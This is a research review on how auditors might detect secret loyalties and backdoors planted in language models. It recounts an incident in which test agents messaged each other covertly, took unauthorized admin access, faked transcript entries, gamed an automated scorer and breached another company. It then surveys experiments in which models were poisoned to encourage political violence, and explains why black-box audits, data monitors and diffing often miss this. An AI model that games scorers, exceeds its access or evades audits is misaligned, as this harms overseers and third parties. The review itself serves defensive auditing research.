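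This weakness would be more serious in a search for a secret loyalty. If the model reading the evidence shared the loyalty of the model under investigation, the developer would be relying on members of the network to find it, as Iranian army intelligence probably did in 1953. Investigators would need people or a model from another developer to check at least part of the work.

The agents also faked entries about what an agent did in at least 96 transcripts, although all the fakes that investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer and discussed this openly in their reasoning, but they rarely showed any interest in hiding from people.

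### How long discovery took

OpenAI had warnings well before July. According to its report, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents had improvised a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the package store. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. It then rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. The people leading the response had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered.

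The attack moved much faster, with agents going from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several of the company's systems in under 13 hours. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, eight days after the attack began, OpenAI received the alert that led to its response, which was about activity in its own systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its part in the breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

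OpenAI has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote down their plans, but the company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for.

A model trained to conceal its loyalty would probably give fewer warning signs than the July agents did. Those agents generated enough traffic to crash a server and broke into another company, yet OpenAI took 68 days from the first message to respond fully. Nobody can estimate from this how long it would take to find copies that leave their real purpose out of their reasoning and never contact one another.

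The incident also cannot show whether the research model had a hidden loyalty, because neither investigation reported testing for one. The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and they could not question the model because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from research use. OpenAI still has the weights, so it could allow a test later.

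## Models built with a narrow secret loyalty: questioning against data checks

If OpenAI let auditors question the research model that attacked Hugging Face and the auditors found no secret loyalty, nobody could tell whether the model had none or the audit was too weak to find it. Researchers can measure an audit's strength by planting a loyalty themselves and counting how often the audit finds it. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger did this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026). They questioned their models in several ways and also checked whether someone reading the training data would have noticed the loyalty.

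### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models, whose weights anyone can download, in three sizes: 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained each model to favour the same politician, whom they call A. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model was meant to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant, including when an equally extreme user supported someone else.

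The researchers tested the models on conversations written by an AI model that had not written any of the training data. Models of all three sizes acted on the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the 200 conversations that met the activation condition. When the user supported A but had no extreme intentions, they acted on it in between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of conversations. When the user was extreme but supported another politician, no model acted on it more than once in 100 conversations.

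Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each conversation showed the loyalty. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, and in all five the judge had reported a loyalty that was not there. Of the 14 activations they checked under the right condition, 12 were genuine. If that proportion holds for the rest, the true activation rate is closer to 60 per cent than 70.

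The rates also depend on the test. In an earlier post about the experiment, Lamerton and Roger reported activation rates of 85 to 93 per cent for the three model sizes when tested on conversations closer to the training data. But those models also activated in 15 to 27 per cent of the situations where they should not have, which would make them much easier to catch.

In a fourth model, trained on a cruder set of examples, the loyalty spread to other politicians. It activated for them in 19 of 100 conversations, though the hand checks suggest that the true figure was about 13. One politician got the treatment meant for A in 9 of 17 conversations, while another never got it in 11. The politicians who benefited most resembled A politically, so the model had apparently learned to favour A's kind of politician. A clumsily planted loyalty might therefore be exposed when the model favours people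 who had nothing to do with the plot.

The three carefully trained models would have given ordinary users very little to notice. Lamerton and Roger compared each one with its untrained original on everyday conversations, using a measure called KL divergence. At each point in a reply, the original model gives every possible next word v a probability P(v), and the trained model gives it a probability Q(v). The divergence at that point is

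KL = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)),

and the researchers averaged it over many replies. A value of zero would mean that the two models were identical. The three trained models scored between 0.0019 and 0.0043, which means that the words the original would choose were, on a geometric average, only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent less likely under the trained version. Kröger and Barkett's test for changes in a model's answers would have had almost nothing to detect unless one of its questions happened to meet the activation condition.

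### What the auditor already knows

Vetting officers usually start with some idea of what they are looking for, such as membership of a banned party. Lamerton and Roger tested auditors with five levels of prior knowledge. The table shows the best result that any of five prepared questioning methods achieved against any of the three main models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
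|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

The simplest of the five methods was to ask the model whom it served. In another, the auditors wrote the opening of a confession as if the model had begun it, and let the model continue. A variant put the opening in what looked like the model's private notes. The auditors also tried removing the chat format, so that the model was continuing a piece of text about an assistant with a secret loyalty. Finally, they let the model write both sides of a conversation, hoping it would question itself. In one successful run, after the auditors had named A, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote a user message asking for concrete plans and then supplied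 them.

The researchers prepared ten prompts for each method and collected three answers to each prompt. Including the crude model and three others described below, they collected 3,150 answers at the first three levels, and none revealed the loyalty. Knowing the principal's name helped, but the 17 per cent was only 5 answers out of 30. Averaged over all five methods, the detection rate at level 4 was 3 to 6 per cent for each of the main models.

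The score of zero may understate what questioning revealed, because the scoring was strict. An answer counted only if the model named A, identified extreme supporters as the condition and described encouraging them. A model that admitted only to favouring A would have failed, although the name alone would help a real investigator. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, because models often invent secret objectives when asked leading questions. Even with the strict rule, the automated judge flagged 106 answers, of which the researchers rejected 35.

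The small samples also matter. In the earlier post, the researchers collected only ten answers for each combination of model, method and level, and direct questioning never worked at the first four levels. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* likewise reports that direct interrogation never succeeded. With 30 answers, direct questioning became the most successful method at level 4. The two results are compatible, because a method that works one time in six will fail ten times in a row about 16 per cent of the time.

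Before the experiment, Forethought guessed in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that black-box audits could "probably" catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day. That now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties when the auditor has no suspect, though it may still be right for loyalties that are always active. The same note describes loyalties triggered by a password as very hard for audits to catch, and the Qwen loyalty, which is triggered by a particular kind of user, is closer to those.

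### Loyal-looking answers from untrained models

Prepared questions can't adapt to the answers, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri has one model play a user in a long conversation with the model under test, then scores the transcript on scales such as "concerning" and "facilitating terrorism". They ran it 20 times on each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the trained models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of the untrained originals.

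At level 5, the researchers told Petri to play angry, disillusioned supporters of A who were willing to take extreme action. They read the transcripts themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40 per cent of conversations with the smallest trained model, 50 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter model and 40 per cent with the largest. But the smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty to A, showed the same behaviour in 70 per cent. It was a weak model with weak safeguards, and it often helped extremists with whatever they asked.

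An auditor relying only on these transcripts would have found the innocent small model more suspicious than the loyal one. The loyal behaviour is helping somebody who asks for help, so it is evidence of loyalty only if the model refuses the same help to other people's supporters.

Auditors can test for loyalty to a particular politician by changing only the name in a conversation. Lamerton and Roger replaced A with four other politicians when auditing the 7-billion model. Petri's scores were higher for A on three of its four scales. On the prepared questions, the model revealed a loyalty in 18 per cent of answers about A and in 4 to 8 per cent of answers about each of the others. Each percentage is based on only 50 answers and the margins of error overlap, so this is encouraging but not conclusive. When Petri was given the name but not the condition, changing the name made no clear difference.

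Changing the name takes little effort and is more practical than comparing the model with an untrained original, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Reading the training data

Questioning worked only when the auditor already had the principal's name. Lamerton and Roger also tried a check that doesn't require a suspected principal, in which a monitor reads the training data and flags anything alarming.

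For this they trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned conversations mixed with WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Poisoned conversations made up 12.5 per cent of the first mix, 6.25 per cent of the second and 3.125 per cent of the third. The loyalty still had activation rates between 55 and 65 per cent. Questioning these models worked even less well than before. At level 4, no method exceeded about 3 per cent. At level 5, the loyalty appeared three times across 60 Petri conversations, always in the 6.25 per cent model.

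The monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mix and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians. The last column of the table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among those | Range consistent with the result |
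|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% |

These percentages are based on 15 conversations in total. If the monitor had missed one more poisoned conversation in the last mix, the result would have been zero. Picking three conversations from that mix at random would turn up at least one poisoned example about 9 per cent of the time, so the bottom row is weak evidence on its own. The other two results would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

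The paper gives the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned, but not the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor flagged. A rough estimate is possible. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations between them, and the monitor gave nine its top rating, or about 40 per cent. It also raised exactly two false alarms in each sample, a rate of about 2 per cent. If c is the share of poisoned examples that the monitor flags, e is its false-alarm rate and f is the poisoned share of the data, then the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned is

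c × f / (c × f + e × (1 − f)).

With c at 40 per cent and e at 2 per cent, this gives 74, 57 and 39 per cent for the three mixes, close to what the researchers found. The monitor probably stayed as good at recognising poison as they diluted it, but there was less poison to find while the false alarms stayed the same.

The formula also gives an estimate for larger datasets. Suppose that a million documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that sufficed for a simple backdoor. The monitor would flag about 100 of them along with 20,000 harmless documents. A person checking the flagged documents in random order would need to read about 200 to find the first poisoned one, which would take a little over three hours at a minute each. If the same 250 were among a billion documents, the person would have to read about 200,000, which would take nearly two working years.

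This calculation assumes that the monitor reads everything. A random sample of 100 documents from the million would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing any poison. Banerjee and Aarne warn that sampling and manual inspection become less useful as datasets grow, because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant. They also describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get past the model's safeguards.

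A loyalty may leave more poisoned data for a monitor to find than a backdoor does. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor into the same 7-billion-parameter model, and it worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70 per cent, although that total includes conversations in which the model behaved properly. The diluted mixes do not show that a loyalty can survive on less poisoned data, because the researchers kept the poisoned material at about 48,000 exposures each time and only added harmless conversations. The ratio would need testing before being applied to larger models or other training methods, but it supports Kwon's expectation that a loyalty takes more poisoned data than a backdoor.

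Developers could probably improve the monitor as well. The two false alarms in the weakest mix were sexually or otherwise explicit conversations from WildChat, and the researchers think better instructions would prevent many such errors. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a person searching the million documents would read about 20 flagged ones instead of 200.

However, this monitor's task was easy, because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that cleverly made training data may escape such checks.

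When the data check works, an investigator learns far more from it than from interviewing the model. A single poisoned conversation shows whom the model is supposed to favour and suggests when. An auditor who starts at level 1 and finds one can return to the model with the knowledge of level 5, change the names and see whether the behaviour changes too. The papers in Ali Abbasi's suitcase helped investigators in Tehran in a similar way, but those investigators needed cryptographers to read them, while the poisoned conversations are in plain language.

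Data checks require the developer to have kept a complete record of the training data. Forethought proposes that companies keep a tamper-proof log of everything that goes into training, partly so that auditors can return to it after training ends. It would then matter who controls access to the log, because auditors without access to the data can only examine the model itself.

### Can auditors list the principals?

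Auditors without data could still try every plausible name. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority people, made up of senior officials in adversarial states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Banerjee considers either list manageable.

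Lamerton and Roger also suggest testing candidates systematically, but they regard a brute-force search of even a moderately broad list as computationally prohibitive. They would test every principal under every plausible activation condition and repeat each test, perhaps 20 times. The number of trials is therefore

names × conditions × repetitions.

Testing 25 names under 100 conditions, with 20 repetitions each, takes 50,000 trials. Testing 2,000 names takes 4 million. If each trial cost a dollar, the smaller search would cost $50,000 and the larger one $4 million, though both the price and the number of conditions are only illustrative. A company that trains leading models could afford either search to check its main product, but a university group could not afford the larger one and might struggle to pay for the smaller.

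The disagreement is therefore more about conditions than names. Banerjee leaves conditions out of the estimate, assuming that a secretly loyal model would misbehave in fairly predictable ways that auditors can stage for each person on the list. Lamerton and Roger treat the condition as unknown, and their results show how much that matters, since auditors who knew only A's name usually failed. Unlike names, conditions have no natural limit, and if the real one is missing from the auditor's 100, 4 million trials will not reveal the loyalty.

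A list of names can also miss the principal, because the principal might be an organisation or an obscure person who has bribed one of the 2,000 insiders.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a model with a broader loyalty, which pursues its principal's interests all the time, has no fixed trigger for auditors to reconstruct. Auditors could then drop most of the 100 conditions and test each name in a few tempting situations. But the loyalty may show only as a slight preference. Suppose a model does improper favours for most people in 10 per cent of trials and for its principal in 12 per cent. An auditor would need about 3,800 trials per name for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Testing all 25 names would take about 95,000 trials, nearly twice as many as in the first calculation.

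Twenty repetitions can also be too many or too few. The main 7-billion-parameter model showed its loyalty in half of the Petri conversations at level 5, so five repetitions would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. At that number, 12,500 trials would cover the 25 names. But two of the diluted models showed nothing in 20 conversations, even though Petri had the right name and condition. If their true rate under Petri was 3 per cent, an auditor would need about 100 repetitions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the loyalty at least once, and the search would take 250,000 trials.

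A longer list would also produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of combinations, an auditor checking a model with no secret loyalty will get about 25 false alarms from the short list and 2,000 from the long one. But the auditor tries every condition with every name, so the names serve as controls for one another, and the auditor can look for a name that stands out from the others under the same condition.

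Auditors may be able to save work by starting with direct questions. Thirty questions about each name would take 750 answers for the short list and 60,000 for the long one, without trying any conditions. At level 4, at least 10 per cent of each main model's answers to direct questions revealed its loyalty, so 30 questions about A would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of revealing it at least once. The method did much worse on the diluted models. The 7-billion model's answers also sometimes expressed loyalty to politicians it had not learned to favour, so a single such answer would prove little, and auditors would have to compare how often these answers occurred for each name. The method still seems worth trying as a way to choose which names to test more carefully.

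More trials won't help if the model behaves differently when tested. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that these audits prioritise principals and use matched controls, but notes that models can sometimes recognise an evaluation. A model that does may answer honestly about all 2,000 names.

### Work since the experiment

Lamerton and Roger describe their models as the first with narrow secret loyalties. A few months earlier, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had presented 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when asked. The 14 behaviours included secret geopolitical loyalties, so whether Lamerton and Roger's models count as the first depends on how much weight one gives to the narrow activation condition and the named politician.

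*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which Lamerton co-wrote, states that people can already train models with public weights to have loyalties that evade black-box auditing. The experiment supports this claim for a narrow loyalty in models of up to 32 billion weights, when the auditors don't know the principal. It does not show whether the claim holds for much larger models. At level 5, the largest model revealed its loyalty under direct questioning more often than the smaller ones did, but each model gave only 30 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

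Some of the follow-up work so far has come from people connected to the original researchers. In July 2026 the research organisation Apart Research ran a weekend event on secret loyalties, and *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026) lists Formation Research, Lamerton's institute, as a co-organiser. The closest follow-up is *LoyalLens*, a software project that uses a model from the same Qwen family. Its developers report that they could tell a loyal model from a matched control by examining its internal activity, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. Their result has not been reviewed, and it does not replicate Lamerton and Roger's audits because they trained their own models with fictional principals.

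## Finding a hidden goal from inside the model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger questioned their loyal models and had a monitor read the training data, but did not look inside the models. They suggest that white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, might succeed where their questions failed. A model that favours one politician has to detect, somewhere in its calculations, that this politician is involved, so an auditor who can read those calculations does not have to rely on the model's answers.

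### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game that Marks and colleagues used in 2025 to test white-box auditing. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

The objective was to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give more high-scoring ones. The trained model tried to do this by giving answers that it predicted would score well, whether or not they helped the user. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of biases in the game at 52.

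Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The result supports giving auditors more access, but one team's failure is weak evidence.

The result does not show how much of the success came from interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity represents. Teams that could search the training data might have found the objective there without looking inside the model. But Lamerton and Roger point out that one interpretability method, the sparse autoencoder, could recover the objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions.

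The game also had only one model, which did have something to hide, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A later game by Taylor and colleagues included innocent models. Two of its five models deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the auditors had to identify which models and which tests. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

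As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, that the next layer uses. Nobody can read an activation directly, but auditors can collect activations from many texts and look for patterns that correlate with something they care about.

A linear probe is the simplest way to do this. Suppose that activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. When the model is about to help a user honestly, they average (2, 4), and when it is about to sabotage the user's work they average (4, 2). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (2, −2), so the auditor can use the score

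score = 2 × (first number) − 2 × (second number).

A score above zero means the activation is closer to the sabotage average. A new activation of (5, 3) scores 4 and would raise an alarm, while (1, 4) scores −6 and would not. A real probe works the same way, with one multiplier for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation. A computer usually chooses the multipliers that best separate the two sets of examples.

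It is hard to get examples of disloyal behaviour from a model whose disloyalty nobody has seen. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a partial way round this for the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built. They made probes from pairs of general statements with contrasting meanings, and these probes detected when a model was about to act on its backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin note that such a probe still requires a guess about the kind of behaviour to look for. It is also unclear whether the probes would work on a model that had learned to deceive its trainers in a less artificial way.

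Unlike almost everything an auditor can do before release, probes let a developer check every conversation customers have with the model, including the rare one that meets the activation condition. But most of the alarms could be false. In the earlier example, the loyalty is active in a thousand conversations out of a billion. A probe that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would raise about a million false alarms, so roughly one flagged conversation in a thousand would involve the loyalty. To sort the alarms, investigators would have to look for a name or an interest that kept recurring among the flagged conversations.

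A sparse autoencoder needs less of a guess. Models represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number plays a part in many concepts and means little by itself. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as the sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature and each a is its strength, which is zero for most features most of the time. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the activation accurately with as few features as possible. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for, and label it, by reading the texts in which it is strongest. An auditor can run a suspect model on ordinary questions and read the labels of the strongest features, without deciding in advance what to look for.

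This internal activity can reveal information that a model withholds. In one experiment in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model's activations contained strong signals for "female" while it was refusing to reveal somebody's gender. The paper argues that a model must represent a secret internally in order to use it. That should also apply to a loyalty, but only while the model is using it. If the auditor's questions never meet the activation condition, the principal's identity may play no part in the model's calculations.

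### Auditing by machine

Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team that has learned the answer to a game cannot replay it. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built AI agents that investigate a model on their own and tried them on the model from the 2025 game. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Anthropic also used such agents when it tested Claude Opus 4 before release.

AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, shows how much an investigating agent gains from each of its tools. Four of the models slightly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit it named ten behaviours the model might be hiding, and the researchers counted the audit as successful if any of the ten was right.

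| What the agent could do besides holding ordinary conversations | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have another model write many unfinished texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Have another model set up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Have another model write many opening words for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
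| Push the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but white-box tools helped with some models. The five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind of training, these tools made the agent slightly less successful than it was with conversation alone. No tool improved much on conversation for the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training.

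Useful evidence helped the agent identify some behaviours but not others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in one of 16 audits by conversation alone, but in eight when it could also read the features found by a sparse autoencoder, some of which concerned AI governance and criticism of government. Another model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never worked out what the feature meant.

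Some of the tools also produced false leads. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, it often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Interrogators have the same problem when a frightened prisoner names innocent people. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Since the agent always makes ten guesses and no model has more than one planted behaviour, at least nine guesses in each audit describe something that nobody planted.

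The behaviour closest to a test of loyalty was in a group of models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent to find this. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another when it could make the audited model write the user's part of a conversation. The model kept inventing users who said they worked for Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

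These figures come from an agent built on a small model, and a stronger model might make better use of white-box evidence. The targets may also be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that develops throughout training could be more spread out.

### Before and after training

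A developer usually has several versions of a model, and an auditor can compare two of them to look for what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. It narrows the search by excluding whatever the two versions share.

Kocher and colleagues compare only outputs. At each point in a sample of ordinary web text, both versions give every possible next word v a score, and the auditor calculates

difference for v = (score after training) − (score before training).

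The auditor lists the words whose scores rose most at each point in the text, then counts which words appear most often across the lists. A model that has learned from documents about baking cakes may slightly favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text, without ever writing it there. On models with planted biases, one pass of this method found words related to about a third of the biases, without the auditor having to guess what they were.

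Other methods compare a model's activations or weights before and after finetuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced a method that averages the change in activations over the first few words of many ordinary texts and translates the result into words. A weight comparison subtracts the old weights from the new ones to find the directions in which the model's internal activity would change most, and it can translate these into words too.

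Petrowitsch and colleagues tried all three kinds of comparison on the same five backdoors, planted in a model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model bring up whales, for example, and another made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. They trained one backdoor in two ways, giving six models, and then made a second version of each that left fewer traces in ordinary text, for a total of 12 cases. In each case they checked how high each comparison ranked words connected with the planted behaviour, out of 72,558 words.

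The best weight comparison put such a word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 cases. On the original Musk model, it ranked a word of negative judgement 20th, while the output comparison ranked one 116th and the activation comparison ranked one 2,209th. These ranks are for the best of 12 possible words, and 12 words picked at random would match or beat 2,209th about 31 per cent of the time. On the second Musk model, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word first, but the output comparison ranked none higher than 31,740th. Other changes to the whale model hid the behaviour from the weight comparison but not from the other two, so auditors need more than one method.

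The rankings can't be read as detection rates, because the researchers had to know which words to look for to calculate them. A real auditor wouldn't know, and would be reading a list in which "whale" might appear among dozens of other words. The poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. Lamerton and Roger's most diluted mix contained about 3 per cent, and in a large training run the share could be far smaller, in which case the most visible changes would probably come from the legitimate training.

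False alarms are a problem for all these methods because any training changes a model. *SilentCall* (2026) therefore compares a suspect model with a control given the same training without the poisoned examples. The poisoned models differed more from the original model than the controls did, but comparing activations barely distinguished them from the controls in the smaller of the models tested.

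The control also has to resemble the suspect in other respects. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a weight test that caught every backdoor in the study and at first seemed to raise no false alarms, but all the innocent models had gone through the same training procedure. When the test also included models that had changed more slowly during training, it wrongly flagged two of the six innocent models. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's changes removed both errors. Six models are too few to show that the adjusted test is reliable, since a test that wrongly flags a quarter of innocent models would still clear all six about 18 per cent of the time.

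*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to learn one dictionary of features for two models and looks for features that only one of them uses. Some of these apparent differences come from how the dictionary was learned, not from the models. An auditor can check a feature by strengthening or weakening it and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have used this technique to identify the features responsible for misaligned behaviour in a retrained model.

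### Special treatment for one person

A test for loyalty looks for one person or organisation whose wishes influence the model more than those of others in a similar position. Finding the person's name inside the model is weak evidence of loyalty, because models learn a lot about famous people from ordinary text. Such text associates presidents with command and obedience, so a probe for authority would score a president higher than a dentist in almost any model.

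Auditors can remove much of this effect by comparing the suspected principal with people of similar rank, fame and politics, and by doing so both before and after the training under suspicion:

extra change for A = (A after − A before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose a politician, A, scores 70 on the authority probe before training and 85 afterwards, while similar politicians average 60 before and 62 afterwards. Someone who saw only the later version would find a gap of 23 points. Ten of those points were there before training, probably because A was better known, so the gap grew by 13 during training. These numbers are invented, and nobody has established how large a change would be suspicious.

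Training can also teach a model more about someone without making it loyal. In their Musk experiment, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same questions about Musk as the backdoored model, but with neutral answers. One of their methods looks for words that a model has learned to respond to. For the backdoored model, it ranked "musk" first, with "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" close behind. But it also ranked Musk's name or companies highly for the control, which was trained on just as much text about him. Words of negative judgement did distinguish the two models, because only the backdoored one had learned to disparage him.

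An auditor looking for a loyalty should therefore give more weight to signs of how a model treats a person than to signs that it is representing that person. Even signs of favourable treatment can have an innocent origin. A model trained on many admiring profiles of an executive may favour him without anyone intending it, as may have happened with Grok and Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not include such a model as a control, and they acknowledge that their methods can describe what training changed but cannot establish whether the change is a backdoor.

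Favouritism towards an obscure principal would be harder to explain away, but auditors are less likely to think of testing for it. A list of words from a model comparison might help by including a name they would not have thought to try.

If other researchers confirm the LoyalLens result, auditors could look for a loyalty without first finding what activates it. The LoyalLens principals were fictional, so the method would still need testing on a real politician, about whom the control model also knows a great deal.

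### When there is no original to compare

Many organisations use models they did not train, and may have only one version of the model. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for models with public weights. The company claims that the scanner detects backdoors with few false alarms, according to The Hacker News (2026). The scanner relies on the measurable effects that a trigger has inside a model, so it might miss a loyalty that works without a fixed trigger.

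That November, Microsoft researchers published a harder test in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). They had found that they could plant a backdoor in a finished model by altering a very small part of it, without retraining. They then gave 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones to two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each auditor had up to two hours with one model at a time. It could inspect the model's weights and run it, but had no original to compare it with. The researchers also built a simpler statistical detector and tried it on a smaller set of models.

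| Auditor | Altered models flagged | Unaltered models flagged | Unaltered models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 (1%) | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 (2%) | 96 of 103 (93%) |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) | 28 of 31 (90%) |

Astra was usually right when it flagged a model, but it never declared one clean. It returned no verdict for nearly all the unaltered models. Opus did clear models, but these included 47 that the researchers had altered. A buyer checking whether a model is safe would therefore learn little when Astra returned no verdict, and could not fully rely on Opus's approval.

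The detector found the most altered models, but its false alarms would be a serious problem if such models were rare. If one model in a thousand were altered this way, the detector would flag about 98 of the thousand, and at most one of those would be altered. The researchers also trained and tested the detector on variants of one alteration method, applied to only three original models, so it might do worse on new methods or models.

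Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The comparison makes the alteration easier to notice because ordinary training changes weights broadly, whereas these edits change a small number of them a great deal. Comparison also helped in a smaller study, *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), which examines models whose tendency to refuse harmful requests has been removed. A fixed threshold missed one such model, but a comparison with a reference model caught it.

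AI auditors can sometimes pick out the suspicious model from several candidates by reading only their weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), even a fairly small auditor succeeded in 23 of 28 attempts at the easiest version of this task. Stronger auditors often identified the suspicious model but could not tell what it would do. If the model had a secret loyalty, investigators would still not know who its principal was.

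Comparing a model with its original can help find a planted loyalty only if the original is clean. A hospital that downloads a model can compare its copy with the developer's to see whether anyone tampered with it on the way. But if an insider planted the loyalty during training, the two copies will match. The developer would then need a version from before the insider's work to compare against, and would have to know when that work began. If the loyalty entered with the earliest training data, there would be no clean version.

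### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can read a model's written reasoning, which Banerjee compares to making a human sleeper agent wear an EEG at all times. Written reasoning is easier to use than activations because anyone can read it and another model can check millions of pages. Grok's reasoning showed it searching for Musk's opinions, and OpenAI thinks monitoring written reasoning would have given more than a day's warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

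The comparison with an EEG is too favourable in one respect. The wearer cannot simply decide to leave out the electrical activity that an EEG records, but written reasoning is text that the model produces, and further training can change that text without changing the decision that follows it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The report did not concern a secret loyalty, but it supports Banerjee's expectation that the developer's advantage would shrink as models grew more capable.

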